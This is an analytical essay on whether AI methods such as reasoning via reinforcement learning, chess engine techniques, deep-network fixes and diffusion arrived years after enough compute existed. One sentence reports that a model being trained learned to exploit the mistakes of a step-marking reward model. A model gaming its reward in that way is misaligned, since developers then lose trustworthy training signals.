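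Training reinforces every token in a right answer equally, including those in wrong turns. But if right answers contain more checking than wrong ones, then over thousands of questions the model learns to check its work more often. In DeepSeek's main run, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had trained the model to use them.

### Why a weak model learns nothing

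If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing about solving it. The same happens if all 16 are right. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is:

1 − (1 − p)^16 − p^16

DeepSeek used 32 questions per training step, which gives these figures if all the questions are equally hard:

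| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group | Useful questions per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 5 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 31 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 26 |

The main run had 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million answers. If only one answer in a million had been correct, only about five groups of answers in the whole run would have given the model anything to learn from.

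In the formula, the share of useful groups falls gradually as the success rate approaches zero. When success rates are below about 1%, a model with a tenth of another's success rate needs about ten times as many samples to get the same number of useful groups. So a developer can, up to a point, make up for a weaker base model by using more compute during reinforcement learning. Starting with easier questions takes less compute, because practice on those can raise the success rate on harder ones.

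### From scratchpads to DeepSeek-R1

A Transformer does a fixed amount of calculation before it produces each token, so it has to write out intermediate steps to do more calculation on a hard problem. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) called these steps a scratchpad in *Show Your Work*. They trained models with 2 million to 1 billion weights on sums of up to eight digits, with each carry written out. Above a critical size, these models learned to add, while models trained to give the total directly failed even at the largest size. A scratchpad also raised the accuracy of a model with 137 billion weights from 20% to 41.5% at predicting the output of simple computer programs.

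A month later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to reason without further training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the model imitated their style. With PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, the method set a record on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) gives PaLM's score with this method as 56.9%. Without examples, PaLM scored 12.5%, or 43.0% if the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

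Wei and his colleagues found that the method helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. The team also had the large models write a row of dots before answering. This gave them extra calculation but no words to reason with, and it made almost no difference to their results.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then trained a model on its own reasoning. It had the model write a worked answer to each question, kept the correct ones, trained the original model on those and repeated the process. This is close to reinforcement learning in which wrong answers have no effect. So that the model could also learn from questions it failed, *STaR* gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to that answer.

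Their base model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. On a test of common sense, the loop raised its score from 36.6% to 72.5%, about the same as a version of GPT-3 thirty times its size that had been trained on the answers alone. On GSM8K the score rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%. GPT-J also learned addition, although it started with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums. Without hints it learned in stages, doing badly at each length until it could handle sums one digit shorter. The loop did not work with GPT-2, even on addition.

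OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) does not name the base model, but Epoch AI thinks it was probably the same as GPT-4o's. The main test was AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. On the 2024 exams, with one try at each problem, GPT-4o solved 9.3% and o1 solved 74.4%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only to 13.4%, so extra inference compute would not have been enough without the new training. During that training, o1's score rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute used.

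DeepSeek matched this in January 2025. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token. Reinforcement learning alone turned it into DeepSeek-R1-Zero and raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% in 198 hours on 512 GPUs. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed most of this in the final model, R1, by mixing in ordinary training on good examples. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 then available.

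The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero would have cost about $202,000 at rental prices. It used at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount the chips could have done in that time at their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Training the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at least nine times as much. If a lack of compute delayed this method, it was probably a lack of compute for training the base model.

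### Evidence for a threshold

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. The method began to work when the team moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights.

The team also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a small model trains on the answers of a large one. For distillation, they used about 800,000 examples produced with R1.

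| Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math, 7 billion weights | Reinforcement learning | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion | Reinforcement learning | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | Distillation | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Distillation | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Distillation | 72.6% |

A model with 1.5 billion weights scores higher after distillation than one with 7 billion does after reinforcement learning. A small network can therefore carry out this kind of reasoning quite well once it has examples to copy, but it has trouble discovering it by trial and error. Since the threshold applies to discovering the reasoning, a laptop could have run a fairly good reasoning model years ago if someone had already built a large one to teach it.

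Guo and colleagues saw no gain from reinforcement learning on their early model with 7 billion weights, but Qwen2-Math, which is the same size, reached 22.3% (first row of the table). The ordinary chat version of Qwen2-Math scored 7.9%. Alibaba had trained Qwen2-Math heavily on mathematics, so its success rate before any reinforcement learning was probably much higher than the early model's. The comparison is imperfect, because DeepSeek's training recipe may also have improved between the two attempts. Still, it suggests that the success of reinforcement learning depends on how often the base model gets problems right, and that size is only one way to raise that rate.

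Other groups have since used the method on small models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several of these in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, including versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate on a single try. Their training used GSM8K and another standard collection of problems, many of them far easier than those in AIME. So the threshold a model must reach can be lower for school arithmetic than for contest mathematics.

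### Whether training adds new abilities

Yue's group tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems in a single try. Its pass@1, the usual measure, is 1%, and its pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries, is 92%. If training raises the single-try chance to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises to 30%, but average pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

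This is roughly what Yue and colleagues found. The trained models did better with one try, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead with 128 tries. The group concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models' range of answers. Distillation did add new patterns of reasoning.

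A base model with hundreds of tries can get some answers right by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue's group therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME, it had sound solutions to five of the six problems that the group could judge, and the trained model had them for four of six. The AIME samples are too small to settle much.

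Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more solutions by having another AI model judge the reasoning. They compared the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with a version that another group had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. When they counted only final answers, they got the same result as Yue. When they also required the reasoning to be right, the trained model was ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model was trained and so could not have been in its training data.

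The result did not hold everywhere, as the difference was small on two easier sets of problems and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen's group attributes the Minerva result to a mismatch with the training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has physics problems with free-form answers. The judge was also a fairly small reasoning model that may have favoured solutions written in its own style, though the group checked some of its verdicts by hand.

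Wen and colleagues explain why rewarding only the final answer can still improve a model's reasoning. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are flawed and reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.5. A solution's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5 here. Training reinforces a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer, but sound reasoning still becomes more common because sound solutions have an average advantage of +0.8 and flawed ones −0.8.

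On AIME, Wen's evidence is better than Yue's because it covers many more solutions. Neither study provides much evidence about longer training on larger models, since both tested models with at most 32 billion weights. But the dispute doesn't much affect the timing of the method, because both accounts require a good enough base model first. If Yue is right, the base model already contains nearly everything that training brings out. Wen's explanation depends on a base model whose sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than its flawed reasoning does.

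### How much compute reasoning training saves

Epoch AI has estimated how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 without learning to reason. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their training compute, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's training compute. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, it was between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

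The estimate is very rough. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and it had few data points for the curves. It also left out other improvements in training methods, which probably makes the gain look too small. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, a slightly higher score can imply a very large increase in compute.

Part of the gain comes from inference compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it reasons at length. Epoch AI's comparison of Claude models suggests that the training and the longer reasoning contribute about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about 3.

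The gain also depends on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Gains were small on guessing where a photograph was taken and on writing fiction, where a program cannot easily check the quality of an answer.

A gain of 10 would apply to models about as good as GPT-4o. If Brown is right about GPT-2, its gain would have been close to 1, which would mean that the benefit of reinforcement learning for reasoning depends on scale.

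### Worked solutions in the training text

One rival explanation is that the base models improved because the internet changed. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people posted many AI-written answers, often with step-by-step working. A model trained on those pages would already be able to lay out a solution. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say this was unintentional. The data also contained a lot of mathematics and code.

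They tested a narrow version of this explanation with Qwen2-Math, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. Reinforcement learning improved the model greatly, even though it cannot have learned from o1's answers. This rules out copying from reasoning models, but the ordinary worked solutions that earlier chatbots had been producing for almost two years may still have helped.

PaLM is better evidence against this explanation. Google trained it before ChatGPT existed, and with eight examples in the prompt it could solve more than half of the GSM8K problems by reasoning step by step. Later training text probably made base models much better at contest mathematics and let smaller ones reach the threshold, but a large model could learn the basic ability from human-written text alone.

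### Whether anyone had tried hard enough

The other rival explanation is that researchers had good enough base models but did not push this simple method very far. Zelikman and colleagues had most of the idea in March 2022, but they used a model with a ninetieth as many weights as PaLM and had to cap the length of each training round to keep the time manageable. They expected better results from a stronger starting model.

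Many researchers also expected the solution to be more complicated, but DeepSeek found that checking only the final answer worked better than two more elaborate methods. One used a second model to mark each step of the reasoning. It was hard to define a step or to tell whether one was right, and the model being trained learned to exploit that model's mistakes. The other was the kind of tree search that AlphaGo used. Text has far more possible continuations than a game does, and DeepSeek could not train a network that judged unfinished answers well enough.

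Brown's account of OpenAI also suggests that people underestimated the method. He had expected it to take a long time to find a way to get language models to reason, while Ilya Sutskever thought it might not be that hard. A colleague who left after OpenAI discovered the method, but before it announced o1, thought the company was overrating the discovery. He joined a competitor, which changed its whole research programme once o1 came out.

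Others caught up quickly, which supports this explanation. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and did not publish its training method, yet DeepSeek matched o1's AIME score four months later. DeepSeek had a head start because its researchers had published the group-average algorithm in early 2024. A shortage of compute could also explain the close timing, but DeepSeek's base model used far less training compute than the largest models of 2022 and 2023, so its competitors could have trained an equally good one earlier.

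One hint of an earlier attempt comes from Latent Space, which mentions an unconfirmed 2021 OpenAI project called GPT-Zero, in which Sutskever reportedly explored giving models more time to think. If that project existed and failed because GPT-3 was too weak, it would be good evidence for a threshold, but no results are public.

### How early it could have worked

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Nobody outside the company can run reinforcement learning on the original base model, but its success rate was probably high enough for it to work. PaLM's 56.9% on GSM8K shows that large models of early 2022 could produce many mixed groups on school math problems, and GPT-4 was much better than PaLM. GPT-4 would have done badly on AIME at first, but a developer could have started with easier problems, as happened with GPT-J and addition.

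Google and OpenAI could easily have paid for this kind of training in 2022. PaLM uses all 540 billion of its weights for every token, about 15 times as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base uses. A run on PaLM as long as R1-Zero's would have cost about $3 million on DeepSeek's chips, and perhaps two or three times as much on 2022 chips.

Answer length was a more practical obstacle. R1 writes about 8,800 tokens of reasoning for a typical contest problem, and DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 during most of the training. The model with 137 billion weights that Nye and colleagues used in 2021 could handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, and they let it write at most 512, which left no room for a long solution with checks and fresh starts. GPT-4 went on sale in March 2023 in versions that handled 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, which largely removed this obstacle.

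A GPT-4-class base model would therefore probably have been enough for a large jump in mathematics, though perhaps not for o1's 74%. Latent Space's hosts think OpenAI needed both GPT-4 and GPT-4o first, but they call this untested. o1 came out 25 months after GPT-4 finished training. The lag to the discovery itself was shorter, since OpenAI had the method for some time before announcing it. A lag of two years or less fits the moderate form of the timing claim.

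Counting FLOP alone gives a longer lag. PaLM's training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3-Base's, but PaLM was a much weaker base model, with fewer than two training tokens per weight. With the knowledge of 2024, Google could have used roughly the same compute in early 2022 to train a base model good enough for R1. Qwen2-Math may have needed even less compute. If it was trained on about 7 trillion tokens, like the general Qwen2 model, its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as GPT-3's in 2020. The lag would then be four years for a model that beats GPT-4o on AIME, though in 2020 nobody had Alibaba's collection of mathematical text or knew that small models should train on so much of it.

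## Chess engines, whose methods came years after the hardware

Chess is especially well suited to testing modern methods on old hardware, because anyone can slow a modern program to the speed of an old computer and compare it with programs from that time.

### How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess program, or engine, looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, evaluates the positions it reaches, and assumes that each player will choose their best move. Each extra turn multiplies the number of positions. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example with 10 legal moves per turn, where looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Real positions have about 35 legal moves, so a full search 12 turns deep would cover about 3 × 10^18 positions.

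Engines avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found that move A keeps the game level. It then looks at move B and finds a reply that wins the program's queen. It can drop B without looking at the opponent's other replies, because B is already worse than A. If the program always tried the best moves first, it would look at only about the square root of the full number of positions, or 2 × 10^9 for 12 turns.

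Much of the skill in writing an engine therefore goes into guessing which moves to try first and which to skip. Sunfish, a small teaching program described in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), uses several standard tricks. It searches one turn deep, then two, then three, and uses each search to order the moves for the next. It stores positions it has already evaluated, since different orders of moves often lead to the same position. It first tries replies that worked well against similar moves. If its position would still be very good after giving up a turn, it can usually skip the rest of that line.

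All of these tricks are older than Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997, but later engines reduced the search depth for unpromising moves much more. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second, or 3.6 × 10^10 in three minutes, and typically searched about 12 turns ahead, so each extra turn multiplied the number of positions by 7.6. A program that only doubles the number each turn, as modern engines roughly do, could search 35 turns ahead with the same number of positions.

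The other half of an engine is its evaluation, the formula that scores a position. In Stockfish 8, a free engine from November 2016, people wrote this formula by hand. It counted pieces and pawns and gave credit for a sound pawn structure, mobile pieces and a safe king, according to *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020).

### Stockfish 8 at the speed of old computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), Stockfish 8 played 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and against older engines with known ratings. Hippke slowed Stockfish by limiting how many positions it could search, and worked out which computers could have searched that many in a tournament game.

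The program had an Elo rating of about 3,400 at full speed and about 3,000 at the speed of a good 1997 desktop computer. It fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at the speed of a 100 MHz 486, an ordinary personal computer chip from 1994. Deep Blue, which reached that level three years later, needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Hippke estimated the hardware overhang at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

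This estimate is based on a comparison with other programs for personal computers, which reached Kasparov's level only around 2005. The gap with Deep Blue is much wider. Moravec put Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, about 40,000 times the 486's 70 MIPS.

Hippke repeated the work a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measured speeds of Stockfish on old chips instead of general speed ratings. The new estimate is that a home computer running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov in 1997, rather than 1994. The engines of the time reached that level on home computers in about 2006. The new measurements also show that the benefit of extra compute shrinks quickly.

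| Positions searched per move | Elo rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

The later date, 1997, looks too cautious. By this table, Stockfish 8 needs about 80,000 positions per move to play as well as Kasparov. The 1997 match allowed an average of three minutes per move, so about 460 positions a second would have been enough. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second. A 386 from 1989 reached about 1,000, though it would have had too little memory to run the program unchanged. The later date makes sense only if the program gets a few seconds per move. Hippke warns that the speeds given for each year could be wrong by a factor of a few, but even a fivefold error would leave the 1995 Pentium fast enough.

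A separate test supports the figure of 80,000. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports over 110,000 games, with ratings tied to an engine that had scored 2,830 on a scale based on games against humans. Stockfish 13, from 2021, beat that engine while searching fewer than 100,000 positions per move.

The top search speed of chess engines has increased surprisingly little. On the best hardware of 2026, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions a second, only two and a half times as many as Deep Blue did.

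### An old engine on new hardware

The reverse experiment is to run an old engine on a modern computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tried this with Rebel 6, from a series that was among the strongest between 1980 and 2005. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish. The gap is clearly huge, but these games can't be used to measure it because calculating a rating requires at least a few draws.

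Hippke compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, but good desktop processors had become only eight times faster in those years. Giving the old version eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the versions on a public rating list. It is 30% of the 631-point gap that the Stockfish team measured by playing versions against each other, which exaggerates differences. Better software therefore accounts for the remaining 50–70% of the progress. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

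An earlier match supports the same conclusion. In *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver (2014) ran that engine on a phone against a leading 2006 engine on a desktop computer about 50 times faster, and Komodo won 5–1. Six games are very few, but if software had hardly improved, 50 times the compute should have given the older engine an enormous advantage.

Thompson and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in strength, with a gain of 242 points for every tenfold increase. But software improved over the same decades as hardware, so this kind of comparison attributes the gains from both to computing power. The experiments are better evidence because they change either hardware or software and hold the other fixed.

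### How much is adaptation to bigger computers

Paul Christiano's question *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) prompted Hippke's second round of tests. A new engine may be better on any machine, or it may only be better suited to the large searches that new machines make possible. Christiano proposed two matches to distinguish these cases. The first would find how little compute the new engine needs to beat the old engine on old hardware, and the second would find how much the old engine needs to match the new one on new hardware. If the ratio of the old engine's compute to the new engine's is much larger in the second match than in the first, much of the progress is adaptation to bigger computers.

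Nobody has run both matches cleanly with the same pair of engines, but the evidence suggests a large difference. Stockfish 8 could match earlier engines with perhaps a hundredth of their compute. Rebel did not draw a single game on a computer more than a hundred times faster than those its author wrote it for.

A better-controlled test exists for SAT solvers. These programs decide whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers use them to check chip designs, among other things. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

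| Solver | Problems solved, 1999 computer | Problems solved, 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the old solvers on the old computer solved 26% of the problems. The new solvers solved 47% on the same computer. On the new computer, the old solvers solved 40% and the new ones 96%. Better software therefore added about 20 percentage points on the old computer and about 55 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

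This is strong evidence of adaptation. MapleSat19 won the main solver competition of 2019, but on the 1999 computer it solved only four more problems than Grasp, which was 23 years older. Someone who invented MapleSat19 in 1999 might have seen little reason to prefer it to Grasp. Glucose did much better on the same machine, so SAT solving also had a hardware overhang, but a smaller one than the results on modern computers suggest.

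### Neural evaluation on ordinary processors

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), a small network that evaluates positions. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the engine can keep most of the first layer's results from the previous position and recalculate the rest. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Japanese programmers had introduced the method for shogi in 2018.

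The network was trained on millions of positions that the engine had already judged by searching ahead, so it learned to estimate roughly what a search would find without running one. The new version searched only about half as many positions per second, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, but it was 93 Elo points stronger in a test of 60,000 games (Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*).

NNUE's advantage depends on how many positions the engine searches. In the test at different numbers of positions, the hand-written evaluation was as good or better below about 800 positions per move. At tens of millions, the neural version played as well as the hand-written one while searching a sixteenth as many positions. Because it takes twice as long per position, it needed about an eighth of the compute.

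The threshold of 800 positions is tiny compared with the more than one million that the 1995 Pentium could search in three minutes with the hand-written evaluation. NNUE would have slowed the Pentium by much more than half, because it lacked the instructions that let modern processors do many small sums at once. Still, home computers were more than a hundred times faster by the mid-2000s, so it is hard to believe that inference compute delayed the method until 2018. Hippke's first experiment, with a different neural engine, supports this. Leela Chess Zero would have played at about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, although its much larger network normally needs a graphics card.

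Training compute explains the timing of Leela, which learned from a vast number of games against itself, better than it explains the timing of NNUE. Suppose NNUE's training took 100 million positions and the engine searched 10,000 further positions to evaluate each one. A single home computer of 2005, searching 777,000 positions a second, could have produced these evaluations in about 15 days. Fitting the network would have taken more time, but a small group of hobbyists could probably have managed it a decade earlier than anyone did. They lacked a reason to try until December 2017, when AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 with a learned evaluation.

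### The compute needed to find the methods

The best objection to the chess overhang is that Stockfish 8 takes little compute to run but took a great deal to develop. Its developers chose many of its numerical values and rules by playing a huge number of test games. A programmer in 1994 had enough compute to run the finished engine but not to play those games. Christiano anticipated this objection when he asked experimenters to leave out knowledge that engines had gained with more compute than earlier programmers had.

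Since 2013, volunteers have lent their computers to Fishtest, a network that tests changes to Stockfish. By November 2026 it had played over 10.3 billion games, using more than 20,900 years of processor time. Most of that came after the release of Stockfish 8. If testing grew steadily at 23% a year, the rate *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) found for the number of tests, about 1,500 of those years came before the release. A 1995 Pentium was more than a hundred times slower than the volunteers' machines, so it would have needed over 150,000 years to play those earlier games to the same depth.

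Developers need so many games because most improvements are small. The 60,000 games that tested NNUE measured its advantage with a margin of error of about 2 Elo points. Halving that margin takes four times as many games. One computer running one-minute games nonstop can play 1,440 a day, which leaves a margin of about 14 points. A lone programmer with that computer would need six weeks to confirm an improvement of 2 or 3 points, and much of Stockfish's strength comes from hundreds of such improvements.

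*Estimating Idea Production* provides a way to estimate how much the testing mattered. It fits this formula to Stockfish's history, where A is the efficiency of the software and I is the number of tests per day:

yearly growth rate of A = θ × I^0.39 / A^0.48

The constant θ sets the overall pace. Doubling the number of tests makes progress about 31% faster, and every doubling of efficiency makes further progress about 28% slower. Suppose a project with full testing makes its engine 100 times more efficient, the low end of Hippke's estimate. With less testing over the same number of years, the formula gives these gains:

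| Tests, relative to the full project | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| One tenth | 21 |
| One hundredth | 6 |
| One thousandth | 2.4 |

Computers of the mid-1990s could have done about a hundredth as much testing at the same depth. By this calculation, a project then with the same number of machines and years would have gained a factor of 6 instead of 100. On a logarithmic scale, the shortage of testing would explain about 60% of the overhang.

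That is probably too high. The link between testing and progress is statistically clear but not very strong, and volunteers may lend more computers when the engine is already improving quickly. More importantly, much of the progress came before Fishtest existed. On the rating list that Silver quotes, which tests engines on similar hardware, the best engine of 2014, Komodo, was about 500 points above a leading engine of 2005. Komodo was a commercial program by a small team without a volunteer network, and it beat Stockfish in the final of the main engine championship in both 2014 and 2015. Its programmers also played many test games, but they cannot have had nearly as much compute.

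The largest improvements also took the fewest games to confirm. After 100 games the margin of error is about 50 points, small enough to detect the 93-point gain from NNUE. If someone had thought of searching unpromising moves less deeply and implemented it well, an overnight test on a single computer could have shown that it helped.

The compute needed for testing therefore explains perhaps half of the overhang, again on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of about 10 equals about five years of hardware progress at the pace of the 1990s. During those years, programmers had computers fast enough to run a much better engine and to test its main ideas.

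## Other advances that the arrival of compute explains poorly

Hardware was also ready years before the method in three advances central to modern AI: the fixes that let people train networks with many layers, the diffusion models that generate images, and the language model GPT-2. Long lags are therefore not limited to fields with few developers and little money, such as chess engines.

### Why deep networks would not train

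As backpropagation works back through the layers, it multiplies the error signal at each one by the slope of the units' fixed function. Many early networks used the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1 and whose slope is never more than 0.25. If the weights are around 1, the signal shrinks at least fourfold per layer:

3 layers: 0.25^3 ≈ 0.016

20 layers: 0.25^20 ≈ 10^−12

The early layers of a 20-layer network would therefore hardly change during training. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem. Larger weights don't help much, because they push units onto the ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had analysed the problem by 1994 in networks that read sequences.

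Rectified units help because their slope is 1 for positive inputs, but they still need starting weights of the right size. If each unit has n inputs and the random weights have variance v, a layer of rectified units multiplies the average squared signal by about n × v / 2, since roughly half the units output zero. Setting v to 2/n keeps the signal steady. Setting it to 1/n, which would be right for units that also pass on negative inputs, halves the squared signal at every layer, so after 20 layers the signal's amplitude is about a thousandth of its original size.

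Batch normalisation keeps the signal in range during training as well. For each unit, it takes the totals for a batch of training examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Totals of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network can then learn to rescale the results if that helps.

These fixes let networks with tens of layers train, but extra layers then made the results worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, solved this with residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output:

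y = F(x) + x

The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs for which the network's first guess was wrong.

| Layers | Without residual connections | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The plain 34-layer network also did worse than the 18-layer one on its own training photographs, so overfitting was not the cause. The deeper network could have matched the smaller one if its extra layers had passed their input on unchanged, but training did not find that solution. With residual connections, a block can pass its input on by making F zero. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame, because their networks used batch normalisation and the gradients had a healthy size. Training for three times as long did not help either.

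More compute was no substitute for residual connections. They even saved compute, since a 152-layer residual network needed 11.3 billion multiply-and-add steps per photograph, while VGG-19, a leading network of 2014, needed 19.6 billion. A group of residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.57%.

### What machine each fix needed

Rules for choosing a neural network's starting weights can be worked out with pencil and paper. LeCun and others published advice on this in 1998, and versions for deeper networks followed in 2010 and 2015. Rectified linear units are simpler to calculate than sigmoid functions, and Karpathy's rebuilt digit reader used them in a network the size of one that ran on a 1989 workstation.

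Batch normalisation adds only a few calculations per unit. *Batch Normalization* (2015), by Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, reports that it let the best ImageNet network of its day reach the same accuracy in 7% of the training steps. That reduction would have helped people with slow machines most, so a shortage of compute was a reason to look for it.

Testing residual connections requires a deep network but not large images. Kaiming He and colleagues repeated their experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. With residual connections, the error rate fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56, whereas plain networks got worse with depth. Based on the layer sizes, training the 56-layer network once takes about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, 1/250 of the upper bound for AlexNet. A 2005 home computer running at 5 × 10^9 FLOP per second would have needed two weeks. ASCI Red, a supercomputer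 of the late 1990s, could have done it in under two hours. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009, but plain networks also get worse with depth on handwritten digits, which researchers already had.

Earlier work had also come close to the residual connection. Textbooks of the 1990s described networks with a direct connection from input to output, and in 1998 Nicol Schraudolph used shortcut connections to speed up training. Highway networks, which another group published in 2015, put gates like those of the 1997 LSTM on shortcuts between layers. *All You Need is Beyond a Good Init* (2017) partly solved the same problem in networks without shortcuts, by keeping each layer's filters orthogonal to one another during training.

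Highway and residual networks appeared in the same year, as we would expect if breakthroughs arrive when enough compute becomes available. But both groups faced a problem that researchers had only just become able to see, which was that very deep networks got worse as layers were added. Before good starting weights and normalisation, these networks did not train at all. Some of the delay came from having to solve these problems in order.

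A defender of the timing claim can answer that few people trained deep networks while training was slow. At 18 layers, residual connections improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. To discover their value in 2005, someone would have had to spend two weeks per run on much deeper networks without any sign that depth would help. Gwern's argument that failed experiments have to use little time and compute probably explains why so many of the fixes came between 2010 and 2015. It works less well for rectified units and starting weights, which help in networks of ordinary depth. A doctoral student could also have waited two weeks for a run on a home computer. If a few dozen more people had worked on neural networks in 2005, they might well have found all four fixes.

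### Diffusion models

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion models in 2015. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, the program mixes random noise into a real image at one of 1,000 levels. The highest level leaves about 0.6% of each pixel's original value. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network 1,000 times, removing a little noise each time.

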